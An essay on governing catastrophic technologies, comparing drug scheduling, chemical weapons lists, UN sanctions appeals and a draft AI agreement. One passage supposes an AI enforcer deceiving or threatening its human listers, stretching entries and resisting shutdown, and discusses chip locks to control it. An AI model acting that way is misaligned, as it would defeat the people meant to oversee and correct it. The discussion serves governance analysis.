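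A company that gets a match still learns that one piece is on the list, so the operators have to limit how many checks anyone can make. Customers also can't see whether the list contains harmless sequences, so cleared reviewers have to check for those too. A more basic limit is that the method needs something exact to compare. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, but two scientists could describe the same experiment in different words, and the fingerprints would not match. Cryptographic screening can therefore protect a list of data hazards when somebody orders a product, but it can't screen research proposals for dangerous ideas.

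### Which entries should stay secret?

The rule-of-law objection to secret prohibitions is that people can't obey a rule they can't read, so it is unjust to punish them for breaking it. Even Hobbes, who let his sovereign censor books, thought a ruler's commands had to be made known before they counted as laws. The Atomic Energy Act reduces the injustice by publishing a definition of what it restricts, and the criminal provision that Mark and Scher quote applies to people who intend to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

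Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Outsiders could suspect a commercial motive behind China's proposed export controls on solar technology because China had published them. If the list were secret, outsiders couldn't tell an entry that protected a member's industry from one that prevented a plague.

These objections are strongest when an entry affects many people or carries a penalty, and much weaker when the enforcer only stops a transaction. A customer whose DNA order fails a secret check loses the order and perhaps some time, and can ask for a review. A reasonable compromise would let secret entries justify refusals and private orders to stop, with punishment only for people who continue after receiving such an order.

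The case for secrecy is strongest when an entry describes a specific method that few people know and a small team could soon use. It is weak for a well-known field, and weaker still for a compute threshold, because publishing the threshold gives developers a clear rule and helps attackers very little. Publicity may be the better protection against more distant dangers. When Adamala and her colleagues publicly warned about mirror bacteria, they thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and they needed many honest laboratories to avoid the work. If a small team could have made one within a month, it would have been wiser to warn the few laboratories involved privately.

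A list of permitted methods is safer to publish than a list of forbidden ones. Someone reading the draft agreement's whitelist could not tell whether a method was missing because it was dangerous or because nobody had submitted it. But a whitelist works only if everything else is forbidden, so an enforcer that used one to keep its secrets would restrict far more research than it considered dangerous.

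An AI enforcer could prevent leaks by showing its list to no one. But it could then stop an experiment without telling anyone why, and no reviewer could check whether the danger was real. Its founders would therefore have to require it to show every secret entry to at least a few people, and accept some risk that one of them would leak it.

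## Can the power to list be separated from the power to enforce?

Letting reviewers read the list achieves little if the enforcer can ignore their comments. An enforcer that writes its own list can also expand its jurisdiction. A longer list would bring an institution more staff and money, and the pressures that lead officials or an AI system to overclassify would also tend to lengthen it. The obvious remedy is to let someone else write the list.

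Designers can divide the work in several ways. Scientists can assess a technology and leave the decision to somebody else, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to invent a danger. A body without inspectors or police can decide what goes on the list, so that the enforcer can't add an entry by itself. People who think they have been wronged can appeal to someone who took no part in the assessment, the decision or the enforcement. Most real systems have some of these separations but not all.

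### How existing systems divide the work

| System | Who proposes a listing | Who decides | Who can block it | How often the decider overrules advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN drug treaties | A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) | A commission of 53 governments | WHO under the 1961 treaty; 18 governments under the 1971 treaty | Seldom on additions, more often on relaxations |
| US drug law | The Justice Department, the health department or a petitioner | The Attorney General | The health department, Congress or the courts | The law forbids it on scientific and medical questions |
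| Chemical weapons treaty | Any member state | All members, by not objecting, or else their full conference | One objector can force a debate; just over a third of voters can defeat the change | Unclear, after only one round of changes |
| EU AI Act | A scientific panel or the European Commission | The Commission | The EU's courts | Too new to say |

In international drug control, scientists advise, governments vote and national police enforce. WHO's committee of independent experts assesses how addictive, harmful and medically useful a drug is. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes under rules set out in UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). Under the 1961 treaty, which covers drugs such as heroin and cocaine, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation, by a simple majority of those voting. Under the 1971 treaty,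 which covers drugs such as LSD, a decision needs 36 votes, but the Commission may list a drug against WHO's advice for economic, social, legal or other reasons. It must still accept WHO's medical and scientific findings.

The Commission usually follows WHO's advice to bring a drug under control. In March 2020 it accepted every recommendation from one expert meeting and brought 12 substances under control, according to WHO (2020). WHO (2026) reports that the Commission added three more in March 2026. It was much less willing to follow WHO's nine recommendations on cannabis, some of which would have relaxed controls. In December 2020 it accepted only one, which took cannabis off the list of the most dangerous narcotics. The vote was 27 to 25 with one abstention, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation*. Under the 1971 treaty's rule, the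 recommendation would have fallen nine votes short.

Experts don't always want a shorter list than governments do. WHO's review of the coca leaf found that chewing it or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose significant public health risks. The experts still recommended keeping the strict controls, because people can easily turn the leaf into cocaine. WOLA, an advocacy group, accused WHO of perpetuating injustice. WHO had proposed no change, so the Commission had nothing to vote on. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can't relax a control unless WHO recommends it.

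Under American drug law, the Attorney General both lists drugs and enforces the controls on them, but must ask the health department to evaluate a drug before listing it permanently. The department's scientific and medical findings are binding, and if it recommends against control, the Attorney General can't list the drug. In an emergency, however, the Attorney General can list a drug temporarily without waiting for the full evaluation.

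A couple convicted of making a drug called Euphoria challenged this emergency power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The US Supreme Court upheld it, ruling that "imminent hazard to public safety" was a clear enough standard for Congress to give the Attorney General. The couple also objected that the same official could list a drug and then prosecute people for making it. The Court answered that the Constitution separates the branches of government and does not dictate how one branch divides its work. A temporary listing could then last at most 18 months, a limit Congress has since doubled to three years.

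The chemical weapons treaty spreads the decision much more widely. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to its schedules, after someone used one in England to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Russia made its own proposal. The treaty's Executive Council backed both, but CBW Events (2019) reports that Russia and Burundi each objected to one of them, which sent both to the full conference. Russia stopped objecting once the other states accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The additions were the first changes to the schedules in the treaty's 22 years. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) calls them an important sign of cooperation when members were mostly accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

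The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. The delay did little harm, because the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use Novichok as a weapon. If the ban had covered only listed chemicals, people could have made it legally until then.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission both designates general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk and enforces the duties that follow. A panel of independent scientists, chosen by the Commission, can alert it to a model that may pose such a risk, even if the model is below the law's compute threshold. The panel can't stop the Commission from designating too many models, but developers can appeal to the EU's courts.

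The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics thought this made it too lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished it, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research to another agency. The new regulator writes the rules, grants licences and inspects reactors, so the reform did not separate listing from enforcement. But it does suggest that a narrow enforcer should not develop the technologies it polices, because it might go easy on its own projects or list a rival's as dangerous. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee, however, wanted its agency to do both so that it would have the expertise.

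### When the monitor wants a longer list

The bodies in the UN drug system have not always kept to their separate roles. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) describes how the International Narcotics Control Board tried to extend controls to ketamine. The Board monitors whether governments follow the treaties, but it has no power to list drugs. People take ketamine recreationally, but it is also often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries.

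In 2006 WHO's experts found too little evidence to justify listing ketamine, and in 2012 they again advised against it. They warned that a listing could make emergency surgery harder to get. The Board still urged governments in several annual reports to control the drug under their own laws, and the Commission passed a resolution to the same effect. WHO's experts remarked that international control had arguably emerged "without any scientific assessment of the situation". In 2015 China wanted the Commission to list ketamine formally. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2015) concluded that it could list the drug under the 1971 treaty even if WHO disagreed, but then postponed the decision.

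Hallam and his co-authors favour drug law reform and say little about the harm that ketamine abuse was causing in East Asia. Governments were also free to control the drug at home. But the case shows that a monitor with no power to list can achieve much the same result by persuasion. A narrow enforcer would have far more influence over governments than the Board does.

Governments can also keep advice from reaching a vote. WHO's experts once recommended moving dronabinol, a form of cannabis's active ingredient that is used to treat nausea, to the least strict schedule of the 1971 treaty. The head of the UN's drug office asked WHO to reconsider, and the recommendation never reached the Commission. The experts then proposed a smaller relaxation, but in 2007 the Commission decided, at the United States' suggestion, not to vote on it. Governments can appeal against a vote to the UN's Economic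 and Social Council, but Hallam and colleagues point out that they can't appeal against a decision not to vote. When the Netherlands forced a vote in 2014, only nine governments supported the change.

An independent lister would also need an income that neither the enforcer nor a few governments unhappy with its decisions could cut off. WHO's experts are supposed to meet at least every two years, but they once went six years without a meeting because WHO lacked funds. Regular meetings have since resumed, with the 35th held in 2012 and the 48th in time for the Commission's session this March.

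### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The UN's counter-terrorism sanctions began with almost no way to appeal. In 2001 a committee of the Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had been unable to answer the accusations or have a court review them. The judges reviewed only the European regulation that put the Security Council's decision into effect, and did not claim any authority over the Council itself.

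After Kadi's victory, the EU sent him a summary of the reasons for listing him, listed him again, and fought him in court until 2013.

Cases like his put pressure on the Security Council, which created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Before that, a single member could block a removal. Kadi came off the UN list through this procedure in 2012.

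The new rule helps people listed by mistake, but it would be riskier for technologies. If the committee wrongly removes a financier from its list, banks can freeze his remaining money later, but an enforcer that wrongly removes a self-spreading pathogen may be unable to correct the mistake. An Ombudsperson for technology might therefore have the power to force a new vote, and to remove an entry directly only where a late ban would still work.

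### Safeguards a designer could combine

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed criterion | Officials widen the mandate | Somebody has to interpret it |
| A supermajority to add entries, with easier removal | Harmless technology gets onto the list and stays there | More dangerous technology escapes |
| Expiry dates | Entries outlast the danger | A ban may lapse while the danger remains |
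| Published reasons | Officials decide on grounds that the mandate doesn't allow | The reasons may help an attacker |
| Independent appeal | Officials make a mistake about a particular project | It works only if the enforcer obeys |
| Time-limited emergency powers | The usual procedure is too slow, or a crisis measure becomes permanent | Officials may keep renewing the measure |

How well a fixed criterion works depends on its wording. The 1961 drug treaty covers drugs whose effects resemble those of morphine, cocaine or cannabis. In 2003 WHO's experts complained that their guidelines did not explain how close the resemblance had to be. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is more precise but also needs interpreting.

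The effect of a supermajority is easier to calculate. Suppose a 15-member panel votes on each technology, and each member votes to list a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. If listing requires eight votes, the panel lists 5 per cent of harmless technologies and misses 0.4 per cent of dangerous ones. If listing requires ten, the panel lists only 0.4 per cent of harmless technologies but misses 6 per cent of dangerous ones.

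With 10,000 proposals, one of them catastrophic, the stricter rule prevents about 460 false alarms but adds nearly 6 percentage points to the chance of missing the catastrophe. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if the harm from the catastrophe would be less than about 8,000 times the benefit of a harmless project. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, the panel should require no more than eight members to agree before adding an entry.

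Expiry dates make mistakes easier to correct, but each renewal is another chance to drop an entry that should stay. If entries expire every five years and need ten votes to renew, a dangerous technology has about a 53 per cent chance of remaining on the list after 50 years. If eight votes are enough, the chance is about 96 per cent, and the panel will still drop 95 per cent of harmless entries at the first renewal. It therefore makes sense to require fewer votes to keep an entry than to add one. These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently and judge afresh at each renewal. Real members read the same papers and remember how they voted, so both mistaken and correct entries would probably stay on the list longer.

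Published reasons would have helped in the dispute over dronabinol. The American delegation argued that WHO's recommendation lacked medical evidence, but the Commission is not supposed to judge medical evidence for itself. Hallam and colleagues want the Commission either to lose its broad power to reject WHO's advice or to justify each rejection under explicit criteria.

The Economic and Social Council reviews decisions on drugs, but it also set up the Commission, and only governments can ask it for a review. A scientist whose work the enforcer had stopped would need to be able to appeal herself, to judges whom neither the lister nor the enforcer had appointed.

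Emergency powers need a renewal rule as well as a time limit. The thirty-day changes in the draft agreement on superintelligence would be safer if reissuing one required a full vote.

### Who could resist a true singleton?

All these safeguards depend on someone who can refuse to comply with a decision. The European court could help Kadi because the Security Council relies on governments to freeze bank accounts. If the Council had been able to freeze his account itself, the judgment would have had no practical effect.

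Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, nobody could restrain the two leading members, the United States and China, except each other. If the United States bombed a data centre, the Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the United States sits on the Council and could probably veto a finding against itself, because all "proactive" decisions require consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled their dispute procedure partly on the chemical weapons treaty, which encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but their article on disputes mentions no outside court. China could still retaliate, and that threat may restrain the United States more than the review would.

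A true singleton has no equal that could retaliate against it. If it were an institution, its founders could leave troops and inspectors under the control of national governments, but then a government could refuse to enforce a ban on its own territory. The founders could instead try to make the enforcer stronger than any one state but weaker than most of them together. For example, it might depend on money and staff from nine regions and be able to operate with the support of any five, so five regions would have to withdraw their support to stop it. This would no longer be a singleton in the full sense, because a majority of the regions could overrule it. It would also fail to stop a dangerous project that five regions wanted.

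If the enforcer were an AI system, its designers could try to build the separation into it. The system might act only against technologies whose listings were digitally signed by, say, seven of ten independent listers. Cryptography can make such signatures practically impossible to forge, but it can't ensure that the system will refuse to act without them.

The system's goal would therefore matter a great deal. If the designers told it to prevent catastrophes and treated the listers' signatures as a restriction, it would have a reason to get round the restriction whenever the listers rejected an entry it thought necessary. It might deceive or threaten them, or interpret an existing entry very broadly. A system whose only goal was to enforce whatever the listers had signed would have less reason to want a longer list. It might prefer a shorter one, which would be easier to enforce, so the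 designers would have to make it indifferent to what the list contained. Nobody knows how to give a very capable AI a goal this precise and be sure it will keep it. The separation would depend entirely on the design, and if the design failed, the listers could not restore it.

Britain's drug policy shows that a government can keep overruling its expert advisers even after they protest. In 2008 and 2009 the government rejected its expert council's advice on cannabis and ecstasy, saying that "our advisers will advise us, and we will decide". It then dismissed the council's chairman, David Nutt, over his views on how the two drugs compared with alcohol and tobacco, and six members resigned. The protest led to new guidelines on how ministers should treat scientific advisers. But in 2013 the Home Secretary decided to ban khat, a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, against the council's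 advice.

Those advisers could at least complain to newspapers, Parliament and voters. The listers for a singleton could also complain to the public, but the public could not make the singleton listen. The listers would have more influence if they controlled something the singleton needed. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that disable AI chips unless several countries keep approving them, as a way to deter a country from leaving their agreement. An AI enforcer could run on such chips, with the listers renewing the approval every month. If the enforcer ignored them, they could shut it down by not renewing, without having to defeat it.

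That would give anyone who wanted to escape the enforcer a strong reason to bribe or kidnap the listers, and a shutdown would leave the world without protection until somebody replaced the system. The locks would also work only as long as the enforcer couldn't obtain other chips, which might be easy for an authority with the power to inspect every chip factory in the world.

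## Does the power to classify amount to control over science and innovation?

An enforcer that nobody could restrain could take over science. Even one that kept to its mandate might control a good deal of science by deciding what counts as dangerous. Whether it would depends partly on what "control" means. A ministry that tells scientists which problems to work on controls science in a strong sense. A fire inspector who can close a laboratory has much less control, because once the chemists have fixed the wiring, he has no say in what they study.

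The classification power is a power to forbid, so it resembles the inspector's. But anyone who can forbid enough can also direct. If an authority bans nine of the ten ways of studying a problem, it has in effect chosen the tenth. Five measures help to show how far a particular authority has gone in that direction:

1. The share of research that must ask permission.
2. The discretion in the criterion, or how far two honest officials could disagree about the same project.
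3. The reach of monitoring into permitted work.
4. The power to enlarge the mandate, including who can stop somebody from enlarging it.
5. The ease of reversing a mistaken restriction.

How much an authority forbids can differ greatly from how much it monitors. For example, an authority that forbids only one method might still watch every laboratory in the world to make sure nobody uses it.

### Three systems compared

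The table applies these measures to the Wassenaar export controls, the American recombinant DNA committee before it gave up case review, and the draft agreement on superintelligence.

| Measure | Wassenaar export controls | Recombinant DNA committee | Draft agreement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that must ask permission | Very little at home; exports of listed goods and know-how | Gene transfer trials, mainly at institutions that took NIH money | Training runs above 10²² FLOP; much work on general AI methods and AI chips is monitored or banned |
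| Discretion in the criterion | Low for technical thresholds, high for catch-all rules | High, since it judged case by case | High, with words such as "significantly" |
| Monitoring of permitted work | Little, and each government does its own | Little; it had no inspectors | Extensive, covering chips, code and researchers |
| Power to enlarge the mandate | Any of 42 members can block a common entry, but each can add to its own list | NIH decided | The Technical Body, unless the United States or China objects |
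| Ease of reversal | Slow; any member can block a removal | Easy; NIH ended the reviews itself | Hard; there is no expiry date, and the United States or China can block a relaxation |

The recombinant DNA committee had the least control of the three. It had plenty of discretion, but only over a small field, and its parent agency could end the reviews at any time.

Export controls can restrict research within a country. Scher and colleagues point out that under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as an export, so a university laboratory with foreign students can need a licence without sending anything abroad. The controls can also change who governs a field. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, a 2019 paper on the rules for intrusion software, argues that the episode moved the internet slightly towards government control, even though Wassenaar's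 members exempted people who report security flaws. It also argues that the rules are unlikely to stop surveillance tools from spreading. If both judgements are right, governments gained some influence over security research without getting the protection they wanted.

The draft agreement gives its officials by far the most control, at least over AI. Besides overseeing training and research, the Technical Body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many are made worldwide each year. The agreement's definition of "dangerous AI activities" also lets the Technical Body elaborate and change their scope over time.

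Leaving would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. So a government that thought the restrictions were mistaken could not withdraw and demonstrate that the forbidden research was safe. Scher and colleagues would answer that such a demonstration could kill everyone, which is why the rule exists.

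### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill discussed a small version of this problem in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that a government may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought prevention was far more open to abuse, because almost anything people legitimately do could make some crime easier.

Mill used the sale of poison as his example. If people bought it only to commit murder, the government could ban it. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would hurt those buyers too. Mill would have made sellers label poisons and record each buyer's name, the amount and the stated purpose. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would always cost money and some people couldn't get one. In the terms used for research, he preferred notification to default-deny.

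Mill's worry applies easily to catastrophic technology. An official who wanted to restrict a branch of statistics could truthfully say that AI developers use it. But Mill's remedy depends on punishment. A poison register helps the police catch a murderer afterwards, and the prospect of being caught deters others. Nobody can rely on punishment after an event that kills a billion people, and the person responsible may be dead too. A narrow enforcer's power would therefore be almost entirely preventive, the kind Mill trusted least. He would probably have wanted it to keep a register wherever a ban could wait, and to forbid things only where waiting would make the ban useless.

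### Can anyone steer science from a centre?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that nobody can direct science effectively from the centre. In *The Republic of science* (1962), he compares scientists to people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if each of them can see what the others have done and looks for the next piece that fits. If one person gave all the orders, the others would stop using their own judgement, and together they could achieve no more than that person could alone.

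Polanyi also imagines scientists working in complete isolation. Each would work for a while on familiar problems. But without news of other people's results, they would soon run out of problems worth solving, and science would come to a standstill.

Polanyi was arguing against governments that wanted to plan research for the public good. A narrow enforcer would forbid some research without directing the rest. Polanyi thought authorities could do this much, since he wrote that they can kill or mutilate the advance of science but can't shape it. His argument therefore gives little support to the claim that vetoing some research amounts to directing science.

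A veto may set science back more than it seems to, because scientists depend on one another's results. Suppose the enforcer blocks 100 of 10,000 projects. If no other project needed their results, science would lose 1 per cent of its work. If each was essential to 50 other projects, with no overlap, science would lose about half. The draft agreement would also isolate some researchers in the way Polanyi feared, because it would forbid countries to let them publish or teach banned research.

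Because science is unpredictable, officials can't foresee the benefits they give up when they block a project, and its scientists can't promise that it will stay harmless.

### Would the enforcer stay narrow?

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger policing and global governance in his paper on the vulnerable world, partly because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that someone who looks for new reasons to want more governance should also look for new reasons to want less. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that governance would prevent against an unlikely disaster that it would cause. He also worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving governance in general, to get more of its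 benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

Liberal critics of Bostrom have suggested some of these new drawbacks. An authority can protect people only while it stays in power, so it has a reason to suppress anyone who might replace it. Rapid innovation tends to create such people, as when merchants and industrialists took political influence from Europe's landowners. An authority that wanted to last might therefore find stagnation convenient. It would also want better weapons and surveillance than anyone else, and might develop the most dangerous technologies itself while forbidding them to others.

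This is a strong objection to a world state with its own army. It is weaker against an inspectorate that depends on governments for money and troops, because the governments could stop paying. The objection also assumes that the enforcer's rulers would care about their own position. An AI enforcer might have no such rulers, but if its goal was to prevent catastrophes, it would have a similar reason to stop anyone switching it off.

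Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their agreement, which centralizes AI hardware and tracks researchers. They reply that the risk of authoritarianism is greater without it, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in existence. This is a serious danger if the company can control what it has built. Scher and colleagues doubt that it could, so their case depends more on the risk of extinction than on this comparison of authoritarian risks.

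### A minimal state also judges risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Even this state has to decide which risky acts to prohibit, because it would protect people badly if it always waited until somebody was hurt. Few would say that a state controls where everyone drives just because it bans drunk driving.

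Nozick adds the condition that if people forbid someone to do something ordinary and important because it might harm them, they must compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive and has to find another way to get around.

A narrow enforcer could follow the same rule. Nobody would know which blocked projects were harmless, so it would have to pay for nearly all of them. At $5 million each, 100 blocked projects would cost $500 million a year and 1,000 would cost $5 billion. This would give officials a reason to keep the list short, which they lack under a mandate that ignores benefits. The payments would also tempt people to propose alarming projects just to collect the money, so the enforcer would have to pay only those who could show they had been about to do the work.

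The comparison with driving has limits. Governments know roughly how often drunk drivers kill people, and a breath test leaves the officer little to decide. But an enforcer would often have to judge a danger that had never occurred. The police can also catch drunk drivers without following every car.

Nozick's example still shows that judging risks need not mean running everything. A veto over a few research directions leaves people free to choose among the rest, as long as inspectors can recognize the forbidden work and little else depends on it. A ban on making mirror bacteria comes close to meeting these conditions. A ban on better ways of training AI fails them because hospitals, weather forecasters and AI companies may all use the same methods, and enforcers would have to look at much of their work to find the part that mattered. In such a field, the power to classify does amount to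 broad control, even if officials never tell anyone what to research.

### What would inspectors have to look at?

To verify that people were obeying a ban on AI research, inspectors would need several kinds of measure. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, search warrants |
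| Organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of research before publication |
| AI chips at known sites | 5 | Checks on training methods and on how people use AI models |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Tighter security at AI companies |

Seventeen of the 28 apply to known organizations or known chips, where most of what inspectors saw would presumably be legal. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a power plant does much the same thing every day, whereas researchers keep changing their plans and may not want an outsider to read their half-formed ideas. Scher suggests AI systems could review the code and report only possible violations, so that no human inspector would see the rest. The inspectors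 would then have to be sure these systems were competent and that nobody had tampered with them.

The number of people involved depends on which skills the authorities consider relevant. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate. An agency could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people, but watching 10 million would mean supervising an entire profession.

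The lower estimates are more plausible if progress requires rare skills and a lot of computing. Rare skills may well be necessary, but some of the research needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, half the amount the draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

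Researchers would eventually need more chips to confirm that a new method worked at scale, which would make them easier to notice. But the authorities would still have to either accept that they might miss the early work or start monitoring small clusters, many of whose owners would have nothing to do with advanced AI.

Monitoring could reach much further if AI systems take over AI research, as several companies intend. One of Scher's measures would screen what people ask AI models and what the models answer, to detect forbidden research. If people held a billion conversations a day with these models and the screen wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. Many companies already screen conversations for prohibited uses, but they don't have to prove to foreign inspectors that they have screened them all.

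Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, people could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk and may be among the most effective ways to find secret projects, which would help anyone who wants a ban without constant surveillance. He guesses that outlawing the research would by itself cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, since most people obey the law and investors avoid legal risks, but he calls this figure speculative. If it is roughly right, the authorities would need the more intrusive measures only for the small amount of research that continued, though they wouldn't know in advance who would be doing it.

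### Speeding up defences instead

A ban can require a lot of monitoring, so one alternative is to allow dangerous research and pay for protection against it. Bostrom's differential technological development relies partly on such protection, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, relies mainly on it. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes "defensive acceleration", which means building technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as more secure software and better protection against airborne disease. He prefers technologies that people can use without relying on a central authority.

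Some of Bostrom's liberal critics would speed up invention in general, because defences would then arrive sooner too. Bostrom's urn shows why this may not help much. Suppose it contains 100 balls, of which one is black and another is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that the antidote comes out first. If they draw ten at a time, and an antidote in the same handful as the black ball counts as soon enough, the chance rises only to about 55 per cent. Even this overstates the benefit, because people still have to be vaccinated after a vaccine is invented. Someone who could identify the antidote and develop it first would do much better.

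Defensive acceleration therefore also needs someone to identify which technologies are protective. This can be as hard as identifying dangerous ones, since a cheaper way of making vaccines, for example, might also make pathogens easier to produce.

However, a fund's mistakes in classifying technologies would usually matter less. If one fund wrongly rejects a protective project, the inventor can ask another, and different funds can back different guesses. Nobody needs a fund's permission to do research without its money, and the fund has no reason to inspect anyone else's laboratory. It can also reverse its decision the following year. A fund could still do serious harm by paying for something dangerous that it mistook for a defence, but existing research agencies can make the same mistake.

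The main weakness of relying on defences is that it doesn't stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defences eventually work, attackers may have an advantage for a while. For example, AI systems might be able to attack power grids and hospitals before other AI systems had finished securing them. Better defences would reduce the number of technologies anyone needed to forbid, but probably not to zero.

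Buterin has considered a stronger measure for emergencies. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested that large-scale AI hardware might need weekly approval from several international bodies. By withholding approval, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The approval would apply to all the hardware or none of it, so they couldn't use it against one company or one line of research. They would still have to decide when the danger was great enough, but they wouldn't have to classify individual projects. Because they couldn't make exceptions, a hospital using the hardware to read scans would lose it at the same time as a laboratory trying to build a superintelligence.
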